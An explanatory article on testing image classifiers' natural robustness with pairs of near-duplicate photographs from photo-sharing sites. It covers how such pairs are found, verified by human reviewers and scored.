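# Near-duplicate photographs from photo-sharing sites as tests of image classifier robustness

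## Natural robustness and the idea of testing it with pairs of photographs

Near-duplicate photographs show the same scene or object with small differences, such as two shots of a dog on a bench taken a few seconds apart, or a cathedral front taken from two corners of the same square. Photo-sharing websites hold many of them. Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019), in *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, suggested using such pairs to test image classifiers, the programs that name what a picture shows. A person who recognises the dog in one shot will nearly always recognise it in the other. A classifier that gets only one of them right has failed under a change that happens in ordinary photography and was not designed to fool it. A model's natural robustness is how well its answers stay correct under such changes.

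### Classifiers, test sets and ImageNet

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label from a fixed list, which may be as short as "cat" and "dog". *Do You See What I See?* (2022), a report on automated content analysis, gives as a popular example ResNet-50, a fifty-layer neural network that chooses among 1,000 object categories.

Nobody writes rules for telling cats from dogs into such a network. Its developers feed it a training set, a large collection of pictures with their correct labels, and an automatic procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers until its output mostly matches those labels. They then run it on a test set, which consists of labelled pictures that they kept out of training. Accuracy is the share of test pictures that get the correct label. For a model *f* and *N* test pictures *x*ᵢ with labels *y*ᵢ,

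accuracy = (1/*N*) Σᵢ **1**[*f*(*x*ᵢ) = *y*ᵢ],

where the bracket counts 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, point out that essentially all empirical work in machine learning leans on one assumption about this number, namely that a model with high accuracy on the test set will do about as well on future pictures from the same source.

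The best-known benchmark for classifiers is ImageNet, a database of more than 14 million pictures in almost 22,000 classes. Its creators gathered the pictures through search engines and paid online workers to check them. Most research uses a smaller version from a 2012 competition, with 1,000 classes, 1.2 million training pictures and 50,000 "validation" pictures. The organisers never released the labels of the official test set, and most publications report accuracy on the validation pictures instead. These come almost entirely from Flickr, a site where photographers share their work (Flickr, 2026).

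*Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) reports accuracies of 68.4% and 86.6% on ImageNet test pictures for two classifiers built on large general-purpose vision models. Each figure is an average over thousands of unrelated pictures, so it does not show whether a classifier that labeled a picture correctly would still have done so if the photographer had taken one step to the left.

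### Synthetic, adversarial and natural changes

A perturbation is a small change to a model's input. The easiest kind to study is synthetic, where a program alters an existing photograph, for example by drawing falling snow over a picture of a parked car. ImageNet-C, a widely used benchmark, applies 15 synthetic changes (kinds of noise, blur, weather and digital damage) at 5 strengths to each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures, which makes 3.75 million test images. Synthetic perturbations are useful because the tester knows exactly what changed and by how much.

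Adversarial examples are also computed, but specifically to confuse a classifier. *Benchmarking Robustness of Deep Learning Classifiers Using Two-Factor Perturbation* (2022) describes them as high-quality pictures with tiny deliberate alterations that people may not even notice. An attacker might change the pixel values in a photograph of a cat by invisible amounts so that the classifier returns "dog". Such changes can cause very large drops in accuracy, but they are unlikely to arise by accident, so Shankar and colleagues regard them as a problem mainly when somebody is attacking the system.

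With a natural perturbation, both images come from a camera, and nobody has edited either to make the task harder. Shankar and colleagues show a video of a fox that an object detector (a model that locates and names objects) labels correctly in one frame and as a sheep in another a fraction of a second away.

Papers in this field use "natural" in different senses. *Improving the robustness of ImageNet classifiers using elements of human visual cognition* (2019) applies the phrase "natural perturbations" to the computed changes in ImageNet-C. *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) uses "natural corruptions" for effects such as pixelation and motion blur in tissue images, and *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025) likewise lists noise and blur as naturally occurring. This usage is understandable, because real photographs can be out of focus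 or show falling snow. The 2019 proposal to test classifiers with pairs of photographs depends on a stricter sense, in which a blur added by software is synthetic however realistic it looks.

The strictness matters in practice because only a test on real image pairs can show whether tests on modified images are good proxies for robustness to natural change. In the later version of their paper, Shankar and colleagues call such modified-image tests proxies at best. On video frames, models trained to withstand computed changes improved little.

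### The 2019 proposal

Shankar and colleagues mainly built two test sets from neighbouring video frames. In their conclusion, they give photo-sharing sites as an example of another possible source of natural perturbations. They write that these sites contain many near-duplicates, which are pairs of images of the same scene that differ in time, viewpoint or camera. They then call for similar strategies to "collect, verify, and measure" robustness in other fields, such as language processing and speech recognition. The version published at the International Conference on Computer Vision in 2021 repeats the passage almost word for word.

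The proposal gives no sampling rule, target number of pairs or score. Read strictly, its three verbs describe what the group had just done with video, not photographs, but the steps carry over fairly easily. A tester would collect candidate pairs from a site, have people verify that both pictures show the same thing and deserve the same label, then run a classifier on both and measure how often its answers stay correct. Nobody appears to have published a finished test set of this kind, so the evidence comes mostly from related designs.

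The passage cites Recht and colleagues, a group that includes some of its own authors, who had to remove near-duplicates when they assembled a new ImageNet test set from Flickr. They took search results in order of upload, so events such as the 2012 Olympics produced runs of pictures of a single scene, for instance in the class for the horizontal bar in gymnastics. ImageNet's creators had also removed near-duplicates, and a test picture that closely matches a training picture tests memory more than generalisation. Standard test sets therefore contain very few pairs, and anyone who wants them has to go back to the source of the photographs.

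The number of near-duplicates on a photo-sharing site depends on how often people take several shots of a scene and how many of those shots they post. Repeated shooting is well documented. Jaimes, Chang and Loui (2002), in *Duplicate Detection in Consumer Photography and News Video*, found that on average 19% of the images on a roll of film in Kodak's consumer database were duplicates or near-duplicates of another. Digital cameras removed the cost of the extra frame, and Vonikakis, Jinda-Apiraksa and Winkler (2014), in *PhotoCluster*, a paper on sorting personal collections, note that people now readily shoot a scene several times to get one appealing picture. But someone with five shots of a sunset may upload only the best, so the Kodak figure cannot be applied to Flickr. However, a public site, unlike a family album, gathers pictures of the same landmark or event from many strangers.

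### Edited copies and separate shots

The term "near-duplicate" covers two kinds of image pairs, and the proposal needs only one of them. In *Identification of MIR-Flickr Near-duplicate Images*, Connor, MacKenzie-Leigh and colleagues searched one million Flickr pictures in 2015 and classified the near-duplicates they found using definitions that Foo, Sinha and Zobel introduced in 2006. "Identical near-duplicates" derive from the same digital source after some transformation, which Connor and colleagues take to mean any cosmetic change made with a standard image editor. "Non-identical near-duplicates" show the same scenes and objects but come from different source files.

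The labels are awkward because the term "identical near-duplicate" contradicts itself. "Edited copy" and "separate shot" are plainer. A black-and-white crop of a beach photograph is an edited copy. A second photograph of the same beach, taken after a wave has broken, is a separate shot.

Much of the research on finding near-duplicates is about edited copies. Foo, Zobel and colleagues (2007), in *Detection of near-duplicate images for web search*, define near-duplicates as variants of one original image because they are concerned with copyright infringement and redundant search results. Connor and colleagues also recorded separate shots but built their benchmark on edited copies, which made sense for their purpose. Defining near-duplicates as edited copies is almost objective, and forensic work needs this definition. It is also transitive. If A and B come from one file, and so do B and C,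 then A and C do as well, so copies fall into distinct clusters. Resemblance between separate shots is not transitive. If someone walks around a statue and takes a photograph at every step, each picture resembles the one before it, but the first may show the statue's front and the last its back.

Edited copies do not help with natural robustness. Software computes each copy from an existing file, so the copy is a synthetic perturbation, made by the uploader instead of a researcher. A test on such copies would still have some interest, because it would sample the edits people really make rather than those a researcher thought of. But the copies all share the light, viewpoint and moment of a single exposure, and the proposal is about differences between exposures. Even cropping differs from zooming in, because, as Vonikakis and colleagues observe, the scene may have changed by the time a lens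 has zoomed and focused.

The proposal therefore requires separate shots. But people disagree far more often about whether two separate shots count as near-duplicates, so verifying these pairs takes more work.

### What a pair adds to a fresh test set

When a classifier mislabels a new photograph of a dog, the breed may be rare, the dog may be lying in an odd position behind a chair, or the dataset's label may be wrong. We can't tell which from that error alone.

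Recht and colleagues had the same difficulty with a new ImageNet test set of 10,000 pictures. Every model they tried was less accurate on it than on the original, although they had followed the original procedure as closely as they could. They could not determine which properties of the new pictures made them harder, but their candidates included object size, photographic filters and unusual poses. The new pictures bore little resemblance to the old ones, so the researchers could not compare them one by one.

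A pair of photographs provides the missing comparison because the dog and its surroundings are nearly the same in both, and the correct label is the same. If the model is right on one and wrong on the other, an unusual object is unlikely to explain the error, since the model labelled the same object correctly in the other photograph. The error is related to the difference between the two photographs, which looks slight to a person.

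Pairs also preserve information that overall accuracy throws away. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, who compare a model's answers on an image before and after a perturbation, sort the results into five outcomes. They apply equally well to two photographs, A and B, with the same correct label:

| Outcome | Answer on A | Answer on B |
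|---|---|---|
| Retained correctness (*k*) | right | right |
| Harmful flip (*h*) | right | wrong |
| Correction (*r*) | wrong | right |
| Persistent error (*s*) | wrong | the same wrong label |
| Changed error (*w*) | wrong | a different wrong label |

Here *k* is the share of pairs in which the model classifies both photographs correctly, *h* is the share in which it is right only on photograph A, and *r* is the share in which it is right only on photograph B. Accuracy is therefore *h* + *k* on the A photographs and *r* + *k* on the B photographs. The difference is *h* − *r*, so flips in opposite directions cancel. For example, a model with 80% accuracy on both sides could be right on both photographs in as many as 80% of pairs, if it fails on the same pairs each time, or as few as 60%, if its failures never coincide. It would be right on exactly one photograph in none of the pairs in the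 first case and in 40% of them in the second, although its accuracy on each side is the same in both cases.

Keeping the two answers for each pair matched matters more for photographs from a sharing site than for computed changes. ImageNet-C has a clean original and a damaged version, and accuracy is expected to fall from one to the other. Two near-duplicate photographs have no such order. If chance decides which is A and which is B, the expected difference in accuracy between the A and B sets is zero for every model, however unstable its answers are. The instability shows only when the answers are compared within each pair.

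### What a pair leaves uncontrolled

The photographs in a pair show nearly the same scene, but several other conditions can change at once. For example, two tourists might photograph the same fountain, one with a phone at noon and the other an hour later from three metres to the left, using a camera with a long lens. If a classifier fails on only one of the pictures, it is impossible to tell from the pair alone whether the change in time, viewpoint or camera caused the failure.

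In *You Cannot Photograph the Same Street Twice*, Tan (2026) faced this problem in a much more controlled setting. Tan compared repeated Google Street View images of streets without substantial redevelopment, keeping the compass direction and field of view constant. The images still differed in weather, season, traffic and camera. At one spot in Oakland, nobody built or removed anything between June 2021 and January 2023, but the trees had lost their leaves and the second day was overcast. The less a design holds fixed, the more sources of variation it mixes together, and Tan added experiments that fixed the photograph, the scene or the panorama to separate them. Pairs from a photo-sharing site hold even less fixed, because the photographer's position can also vary.

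The two photographs in a pair share a background as well as an object, so a model that predicts "dog" because of the lawn and the bench will be right both times and will wrongly appear robust.

The million-picture Flickr collection that Connor and colleagues searched comes with EXIF records, the data that a camera stores in the file, which commonly include the time and the camera model. Where those records survive, a tester could use them to separate pairs taken seconds apart on one camera from pairs taken by different people on different days. The records don't show why someone took a second photograph. Often the first was blurred or somebody blinked, so the two may differ in quality in ways that aren't random.

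## Finding pairs of the same scene and checking them

Camera and upload records also let researchers find pairs with the least work. A search for separate shots of the same scene could run in four stages. These records narrow down which photographs to compare, and image descriptors pick out those that look alike. Geometric matching tests whether two pictures show the same physical surfaces, and people judge the remaining pairs. Researchers have tried each stage for other purposes, such as removing duplicates, detecting insurance fraud and building 3D models from tourist photographs.

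### Metadata, licences and withdrawn photographs

Two photographs that one person took five seconds apart probably show the same scene. A program can find such pairs by sorting each uploader's photographs by capture time, without analyzing the images. To find pairs taken by different people, the program has to use another clue, usually where the photographs were taken.

Kargın (2026), in *Which Dwarf Is This?*, collected 1,691 photographs of 306 bronze dwarf statues in the Polish city of Wrocław. The photographs come from Wikimedia Commons, a public archive of freely licensed media, where contributors had sorted them into a category for each statue. Few of the statues had published coordinates, so Kargın estimated the other positions by taking the median of the camera positions stored in each statue's photographs. For 21 statues with both published and estimated positions, the two differed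 by a median of 9 metres. That is accurate enough to narrow a search to one part of a square, but not to distinguish two dwarves on the same plinth.

The direction of the camera helps too. In *Doppelgangers++*, Xiangli, Cai and colleagues (2024) used 258,000 images with a GPS position and a compass reading. If software found many matching details in two images taken far apart, they labelled the match as false. For cameras close together, they calculated where the lines of sight crossed and rejected, for example, pairs of cameras that faced each other across a building. These rules gave them 53,000 labelled pairs. However, the rules assume that people stood a moderate distance from their subject and pointed the camera at it, as users of the app that collected these images did. On Flickr, two people on different hills may photograph the same mountain from kilometres apart, and the rules would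 wrongly label that match as false.

Metadata can also show that a collection depends on very few people. Two of the 122 photographers supplied 67.4% of the dwarf pictures, and 125 of the statues had only one photographer. Kargın searched for each statue with DINOv2, a general-purpose vision model trained without labels. The right statue came first for 93.1% of all photographs, but for only 81.8% of the 1,157 that could still be matched when the search excluded other pictures by the same photographer. The two figures cover different photographs, and the second search had fewer pictures to match against, so the photographer's habits explain only part of the gap. Still, a tester who collects pairs from Flickr should record who took each picture and limit how many pairs any one person contributes.

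Licences restrict the supply further, because other researchers can repeat a test only if they can get the images. Kargın included only photographs in the public domain or under licences that permit redistribution, stored the author and licence with each one, and removes photographs on request. Each removal does more damage to a set of pairs than to an ordinary test set, because it leaves the other photograph without a partner. *MONET* (Aubin, Quintana and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of 104 million images for training image generators, about 19 million of them from two Flickr datasets. One dataset has a Creative Commons licence, while the other's licence covers only the metadata. The group warns that its filters on image sources do not amount to legal clearance. A tester would have to check the terms for both photographs in every pair.

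### Descriptors and the MIR-Flickr study

After the metadata search, software has to compare the pictures themselves. It reduces each picture to a descriptor, a list of numbers that summarises its appearance, and measures the distance between descriptors. Two pictures *x* and *y* become a candidate pair if this distance, *D*(*x*, *y*), is less than a threshold *t*. Raising the threshold finds more true pairs but also lets in more false ones.

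Connor and colleagues searched in this way through MIR-Flickr, a collection of one million photographs that Flickr had scored as "interesting" based on comments and clicks. They first removed 378 pictures that matched another one pixel for pixel, then compared the rest using four descriptors. Three summarise the edges, textures and colours of the whole picture, and the fourth is a perceptual hash, a short fingerprint that changes little when the picture changes little. In the version that Aubin and colleagues use, software shrinks the picture to 32 × 32 grey pixels, breaks it down into coarse and fine patterns of light and dark, and keeps the 64 coarsest. It records each pattern as a 1 or a 0, depending on whether the pattern's strength is above the median. The distance between two pictures is the number of digits that differ.

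Connor and colleagues combined the descriptors with several distance formulas to get 15 distance functions by their own count, though the combinations they list come to 13. With each function, they searched for every picture's nearest neighbours and took at least a few thousand of the closest pairs. A team member sorted each pair by eye as edited copies, "strikingly similar" but not edited copies, or neither. They merged pairs of edited copies that shared a picture, which gave 1,958 clusters containing 4,071 pictures. Another 543 pairs were strikingly similar. These are closer to what the 2019 proposal needs, although some are computer-generated images rather than photographs.

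The team then estimated how many clusters it had missed, using capture-recapture, a method best known for counting wild animals. Suppose that there are *N* clusters, that detector A finds a share *p*ₐ of them and that detector B independently finds a share *p*ᵦ. The numbers found are then about *a* = *p*ₐ*N* and *b* = *p*ᵦ*N*, and the number that both find is about *z* = *p*ₐ*p*ᵦ*N*. The unknown shares cancel, which leaves *N* ≈ *ab*/*z*. A refined version adds 1 to each count:

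*N̂* = (*a* + 1)(*b* + 1) / (*z* + 1).

The best edge detector found 1,225 clusters and the perceptual hash found 1,130, with 754 in common, so

*N̂* = 1,226 × 1,131 / 755 ≈ 1,837.

The matching variance formula gives 570, a standard deviation of about 24, and the paper reports a range of 1,789 to 1,884. Two other pairings of detectors gave estimates of 1,849 and 1,938. Since all the functions together had found 1,958 clusters, Connor and colleagues concluded that they had found almost every cluster and that the chance of a true total above 2,000 was close to zero.

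This was badly wrong. In *Benchmarking unsupervised near-duplicate image detection*, Morra and Lamberti (2019) searched the same million pictures with neural network descriptors, looked through a few hundred thousand candidate pairs, and found 3,825 clusters of edited copies. Their definition was somewhat broader, but many of the new pairs involved cropping or altered colours, which the older descriptors handled poorly.

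The mistake was to assume that the two detectors were independent. If there were 3,825 clusters, independent detectors with those counts would have had about 1,225 × 1,130 / 3,825 ≈ 362 clusters in common, and the real overlap was more than twice that. Both descriptors summarise the whole picture, so both tend to find lightly edited copies and miss heavy crops. Extra overlap makes *z* larger and the estimate smaller. Connor and colleagues knew that dependence would have this effect but judged their detectors independent enough. The printed range covers only chance variation, so it does not account for this error. Anyone who repeats the exercise for separate shots should pair detectors that use different information, such as capture times and uploaders for one and pixels for the other.

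The number of clusters of separate shots rose much more steeply, from 379 in the older search's data file to 10,454 in Morra and Lamberti's search. The University of St Andrews hosts the data files from both searches. The 10,454 clusters contain 18,299 pairs, which are a useful starting point for the 2019 proposal because they are real Flickr photographs and somebody has already looked at each pair. But Morra and Lamberti's definition allows large changes in light and viewpoint, so a tester would have to review the pairs again under stricter rules.

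Smaller collections did not require a search for pairs because their makers began with known scenes. INRIA Holidays consists mostly of its makers' own holiday photographs, which they grouped by scene. UKBench has four pictures of each object or scene, which makes six pairs for each. California-ND contains the photographs from one person's trip, and ten judges identified the near-duplicates among them.

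| Collection | Images | Groups | Pairs | Who or what identified the groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIR-Flickr (separate shots) | 1,000,000 | 10,454 | 18,299 | descriptors, then people |
| UKBench | 10,200 | 2,550 | 15,300 | its makers |
| California-ND | 701 | 107 | 4,609 | ten judges |
| INRIA Holidays | 1,491 | 500 | 2,072 | its makers |

None of the four datasets has labels from ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so a tester would have to add them. Connor and colleagues also point out that Holidays does not record which of its pictures are near-duplicates, and that UKBench does not record how similar its sets are to one another.

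### A small error rate and half a trillion pairs

The one million photographs in MIR-Flickr form about 5 × 10¹¹ pairs. About 23,000 of these pairs, or one in 22 million, are known near-duplicates of either kind. Because near-duplicates are so rare, a detector that misjudges only a tiny fraction of pairs can still return mostly false matches.

The best descriptor that Morra and Lamberti tested on MIR-Flickr found 96% of the true pairs at a false positive rate of 1.43 × 10⁻⁶. If that rate held for every pair in the collection, the detector would return

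5 × 10¹¹ × 1.43 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 715,000

false pairs, along with about 22,000 true ones. Only 3% of its output would be correct.

Morra and Lamberti estimated this rate from a sample instead of measuring it on all the pairs. They took 5,000 photographs without known near-duplicates and searched a pool of 70,000 others for the picture most similar to each. These lookalikes are called hard negatives. A threshold that wrongly accepts 10% of them gives about one false match for every ten photographs. Since each photograph was compared with 70,000 others, the rate per pair is 0.1 / 70,000 ≈ 1.43 × 10⁻⁶. The paper calls this a "projected minimum" because a photograph can have more than one false match.

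They also checked such projections against the false alarms in an actual search. On a collection of insurance photographs, one descriptor produced 20 times as many false alarms as projected when the threshold came from each picture's nearest lookalike. When the threshold came from the hardest lookalikes overall, there were slightly fewer false alarms than projected, although a cap on the results per search may have lowered the count. The figure of 715,000 therefore gives the scale of the problem but could be far from the actual number for a particular search.

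One person could review that many pairs in roughly a working year, or about 2,000 hours at ten seconds per pair. But a collection of 100 million photographs has 10,000 times as many pairs, and the same error rate would produce about seven billion false matches.

The obvious remedy is to use metadata to reduce the number of comparisons. If the million photographs came from 10,000 people with 100 each, comparing pictures only within each person's uploads would leave 10,000 × 4,950 = 49.5 million pairs, and the same error rate would yield about 71 false matches. The real number would be higher, because one person's pictures resemble each other more than random pictures do, and false matches are concentrated among similar pictures. But even if the error rate were a thousand times higher, there would be about 71,000 false matches instead of 715,000. This method misses all pairs by different photographers,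 who are the most likely to have used different cameras and viewpoints. For those pairs, the recorded location can limit the comparisons instead.

### Why copy detection finds the wrong pairs

A threshold chosen for finding edited copies does not suit a search for separate shots of the same scene. To remove redundant images from their collection, Aubin and colleagues first used perceptual hashes and then SSCD, a neural network trained to detect copies. SSCD gives each pair of images a similarity score of at most 1. They treated pairs that scored 0.75 or more as duplicates and kept one image from each group.

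To check this threshold, they inspected samples of pairs in steps of 0.05. Above 0.75 they found crops, mirror images, colour changes and added watermarks. Below it they found related but visibly different pictures, including different frames from one series and different photographs of the same scene, and they kept these for variety. A robustness tester wants almost exactly these pairs below the threshold, but running the software as intended and collecting its matches would produce a set of mostly synthetic perturbations.

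The software is still useful for discarding edited copies. A tester could drop every pair scoring above 0.75 and look for separate shots of the same scene among the rest, but the rest also includes pictures that merely share a subject, and the score alone isn't enough to separate the two. This would probably also discard some true pairs, since two frames from a rapid burst can be as alike as an original and its recoloured copy. Capture times may help identify these pairs, because an edited copy often keeps the original's capture time, while a second shot has its own.

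Both kinds of software also make errors that would ruin a classification test. Pictures of a bee, a bird, a motocross rider and a coffee mug, each showing a small object against a plain background, had perceptual hashes that differed in only one digit. SSCD gave a score of 0.92 to two bar charts with the same design but completely different data.

Descriptors made for recognising places and objects suit the task better. Morra and Lamberti scored descriptors by how often a true pair lies closer together than a similar-looking false pair, so guessing would score 0.5. GIST, an older descriptor of a picture's overall layout, scored 0.85 on edited copies but only 0.56 on edited copies and separate shots together. A neural network trained to place photographs of the same landmark close to each other scored 0.99 and 0.98 on the same two tests.

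A fixed threshold works poorly when the right match may be missing. Kargın removed all the other photographs of a statue and then searched for it. With a threshold that accepted 90% of the statues still in the collection, DINOv2 also accepted a wrong statue for 38.3% of the absent ones. Using the gap between the best and second-best candidates instead of the similarity score reduced this to 19.6%. Most photographs on a sharing site have no partner, so most searches there would have the same problem.

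### Geometric matching and lookalike buildings

A descriptor for the whole picture cannot show whether two photographs contain the same wall or only two similar walls. Local feature matching is better at telling these cases apart. The software picks out distinctive points, such as the corners of windows, describes the small patch around each one, and looks for similar patches in the other picture. It then tests whether a single change of camera position could explain the matches and discards those that don't fit. If many remain, the two pictures probably show the same solid object.

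This takes far more computing than comparing two short lists of numbers, so researchers usually apply it to a shortlist. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, used two stages to find repeated pages in a collection of 400,000 scanned documents. They first described each page with CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, and kept the ten most similar candidates for each page they were checking. They then counted matching points and compared the text on the pages, requiring at least 100 matched points and a text similarity of at least 0.2.

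They tuned both thresholds on 1,472 pairs that they had judged by hand, 403 of which were true matches. The procedure found 82.9% of these and made no false matches, which is a precision of 100%. These figures are probably a little too high, because they used the same pairs for tuning and measurement. Although the procedure made no errors on the 1,069 false candidates, its true error rate could still be almost 0.3%. Ten candidates for each of a million photographs on a photo-sharing site would make up to ten million pairs, and at that rate about 30,000 of them could be false matches.

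Documents are also easier to match than most photographs, because a page is flat and covered in sharp print. The dwarf statues are harder, and the second stage brought a smaller gain for them. With the photographer's other pictures removed, local matching among the ten best candidates raised Kargın's accuracy from 81.8% to 85.5%. Animals are harder still. If a dog on a bench turns its head between two shots, most of the matches will be on the bench. A filter that requires many matches will therefore favour buildings and furniture over animals, although ImageNet has many animal classes.

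Lookalike structures make geometric matching fail by producing too many matches. The four sides of the tower of Big Ben look almost the same, so software finds many consistent matches between photographs of different sides. In *Doppelgangers*, Cai, Tung and colleagues (2023) built a dataset of such cases from Wikimedia Commons, where contributors sort pictures of some buildings into categories such as "North facade" and "South facade". They labelled two pictures of the same side a true pair and two pictures of opposite sides a false pair. They kept only pairs in which ordinary software had found matching points, so the software had wrongly matched every false pair in the dataset.

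Their test set has 4,660 pairs from 16 landmarks, half of them false. They measured average precision, which is 100 if every true pair ranks above every false one and about 50 if the order is random. Ranking pairs by the number of geometrically consistent matches scored 83.4 with a classic matching method and 85.3 with a newer neural one. A classifier they trained for the task scored 95.2. Its input includes maps of where points matched and where they didn't. For example, the upper parts of the front and back of the Arc de Triomphe match closely, but the sculptures below do not. In a version trained on less data, removing the maps reduced the score from 93.6 to 64.7.

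Xiangli and colleagues found the trained classifier unreliable on streets and office buildings, because its training pictures all showed landmarks. Lindenberger, Sarlin and colleagues (2026), in *FlexGlue*, blame the training of the matching networks themselves. The training pairs always overlap, so the network never receives an example that it should reject. The researchers trained one network both to match points and to reject pairs that don't overlap. They also built a test with indoor scenes, where two floors of the same building can look nearly identical.

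A few false pairs can ruin a 3D reconstruction by merging opposite sides of a building into one. A classification test can tolerate more of them. Photographs of two sides of a clock tower have the same correct label, and if people can barely tell them apart, it is still odd for a classifier to get one right and the other wrong. But the tester can no longer be sure that both photographs show the same object. Lookalikes with different labels do more harm, and the geometry of the scene doesn't help identify them, so people have to check the labels.

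### Human review

Shankar and colleagues published the most detailed procedure for checking pairs, although they applied it to video. They picked one frame at random from each video as the anchor and took up to ten frames on either side as candidates. This made 71,660 pairs of an anchor and a candidate. Four expert annotators judged whether each pair had the right label and whether the two frames were similar.

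Annotators could call a pair dissimilar because of significant movement, a significant change of background, a significant change in blur, or an "other" reason. They also had to reject a pair if a distinctive feature, such as a dog's face, was visible in only one frame. They could answer "unsure" about the label. They saw one pair at a time because people who look at a whole sequence often overlook large changes, an effect called change blindness. Afterwards they jointly reviewed all the doubtful and rejected frames, and a frame counted as similar only if more than half of the annotators agreed.

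About 81% of the pairs in each video collection passed. The rest were unsuitable even though their frames lay within about a third of a second of the anchor. The YouTube collection had only one label per frame, even when several objects were visible, and the annotators corrected the labels of 834 of the 2,030 accepted anchors (41%). Without these corrections, a classifier would have been marked wrong for naming an object that was visible but unlisted.

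The group measured the effect of the review by testing the same classifier with and without it, and comparing how far accuracy dropped from the anchors to the worst frame near each anchor. On the first collection, the drop was 16.2 points before review and 14.4 after. On the YouTube collection, it was 10.0 before and 8.9 after. However, the reviewed accuracies printed beside these numbers give drops of 14.6 and 8.2, so the exact benefit is uncertain. Either way, unsuitable pairs and wrong labels accounted for between a tenth and a fifth of the original drop. Photographs taken minutes apart by different people would contain more unsuitable pairs than neighbouring video frames do, so a test without review would probably exaggerate the drop more.

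The grounds for rejection would also have to change. The 2019 proposal mentions pictures from different viewpoints, and a step to the side often changes the background significantly, so the video rules, if applied strictly, would reject many of the pairs that make photo-sharing sites interesting. A tester has to decide beforehand which differences the test should include and write the instructions to match.

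The instructions for labeling California-ND were loose, so the judges often disagreed. The ten judges, one of whom was the photographer, had to mark pictures that looked similar or conveyed "similar concepts" to them. The 701 photographs form 245,350 pairs, and at least one judge marked 4,609 of these. According to Morra and Lamberti, the judges disagreed to some extent on 82% of the marked pairs, so they were unanimous on roughly 830.

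Part of this disagreement comes from the number of judges. If each judge independently had a 90% chance of accepting a given pair, all ten would accept it only 35% of the time, while four judges would do so 66% of the time. Unanimity among ten is a very strict standard, and a majority is more practical. Publishing the votes also lets others check whether a classifier fails mainly on pairs that people found doubtful or also on pairs that every judge accepted.

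Two separate shots that are both similar to a third may not be similar to each other, so groups of more than two pictures need a further check. The University of St Andrews' file of older separate-shot clusters puts such pictures together anyway, which isn't correct in general, according to the accompanying note. One cluster has 59 images. Shankar and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing every frame directly with its anchor, and the same rule would work for photographs.

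### Bias from letting a neural network choose

People who check the candidate pairs can reject bad ones, but they never see the good pairs that the software missed. This matters most if a neural network chooses the candidates, because the classifiers in the test are usually neural networks too. The search keeps pairs whose descriptors are close together, and a classifier that relies on similar features will tend to give both photographs in such a pair the same label. The search therefore tends to miss the pairs on which the classifier's features change abruptly, where it is most likely to fail.

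Suppose, as an invented example, that a site holds 1,000 true pairs, and that in 200 of them a classifier labels exactly one of the two photographs correctly. If the search finds only 40% of those 200 pairs but 90% of the other 800, it returns 80 + 720 = 800 pairs. The classifier then appears to fail on 10% of pairs, when the correct figure is 20%. Checking the returned pairs would not reveal the error, because all 800 are genuine.

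MIR-Flickr shows signs of this bias. Morra and Lamberti warn that its separate shots may be skewed towards those that their descriptors detect easily. Their landmark network scored 0.98 on MIR-Flickr, where neural descriptors had helped to find the pairs, but 0.93 on California-ND and 0.74 on Holidays, where people had identified them. The Holidays pictures may also be harder, with larger changes of viewpoint, so the gap can't be attributed to the bias alone.

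Shankar and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing candidates without a model. They picked a random video frame and then the frames close to it in time. A close equivalent for Flickr would be to pick a random photograph and the next one the same person took within, say, a minute, and have reviewers decide whether the two show the same scene. Pairs by different photographers are harder to collect this way, because people standing within a few metres of each other often point their cameras in different directions. A tester who needs a network to sort through these pairs could have people examine a random sample of those it rejected, to estimate how many true pairs it missed and whether the classifier fails more often on them.

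## How to score a model on pairs

Once reviewers have approved the pairs, a tester runs the model on both photographs in each pair and records which answers are right. Suppose a model gets both photographs right in 850 of 1,000 pairs, only the first in 60, only the second in 60 and neither in 30. The tester can turn these counts into a score in several ways, but one of the most obvious is useless here.

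### Four scores from the same counts

The two photographs are *x* and *x*′, and their shared correct label is *y*. As before, *h* is the share of pairs in which the model *f* is right only on *x*, and *r* is the share in which it is right only on *x*′. The share in which it is right on both is now *b*, because *k* will stand for the number of photographs in a set. In the example, *b* = 0.85 and *h* = *r* = 0.06.

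The accuracy difference, *h* − *r*, treats the two sides as separate test sets. The model is right on 910 first photographs and 910 second photographs, so its accuracy is 91% on each side and the difference is zero.

Conditional accuracy, which Gu, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Using Videos to Evaluate Image Model Robustness*, applied to video frames, considers only the pairs whose first photograph the model got right:

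P(*f*(*x*′) = *y* | *f*(*x*) = *y*) = *b* / (*b* + *h*) = 850 / 910 ≈ 93.4%.

Worst-of-two accuracy counts a pair as correct only if both answers are right, so it equals *b*, or 85%. The disagreement rate is the share of pairs with exactly one right answer, *h* + *r*, or 12%. Cidon, Pergament and colleagues (*Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices*, 2020) used the same idea for photographs from several phones and called it instability.

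If accuracy is the same on both sides, the last three scores are tied together. With accuracy *a* and disagreement rate *d*,

worst-of-two accuracy = *a* − *d*/2, and conditional accuracy = 1 − *d*/(2*a*).

Anyone who knows the accuracy and one of the other three scores can therefore work out the remaining two. When the sides differ by chance, conditional accuracy depends on which photograph comes first. If the 120 split pairs fell 70 to 50 instead of 60 to 60, conditional accuracy would be 92.4% in one direction and 94.4% in the other. The formula 2*b* / (2*b* + *h* + *r*) uses both directions and gives 93.4% either way.

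None of these scores counts a change from one wrong label to another. If the model gave two different wrong labels in 10 of the 30 pairs where it got both photos wrong, its label would change in 13% of pairs, but the disagreement rate would stay at 12%. Cidon and colleagues also excluded these cases, because it is hard to say which of two wrong answers is worse.

### Why the accuracy difference reveals nothing

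If a coin toss decides which photograph of a pair is *x*, the expected accuracy difference is zero, even for a model that misclassifies exactly one photograph in every pair. Gu and colleagues likewise rejected accuracy difference as a measure for neighbouring video frames, because one frame is as hard to classify as the next.

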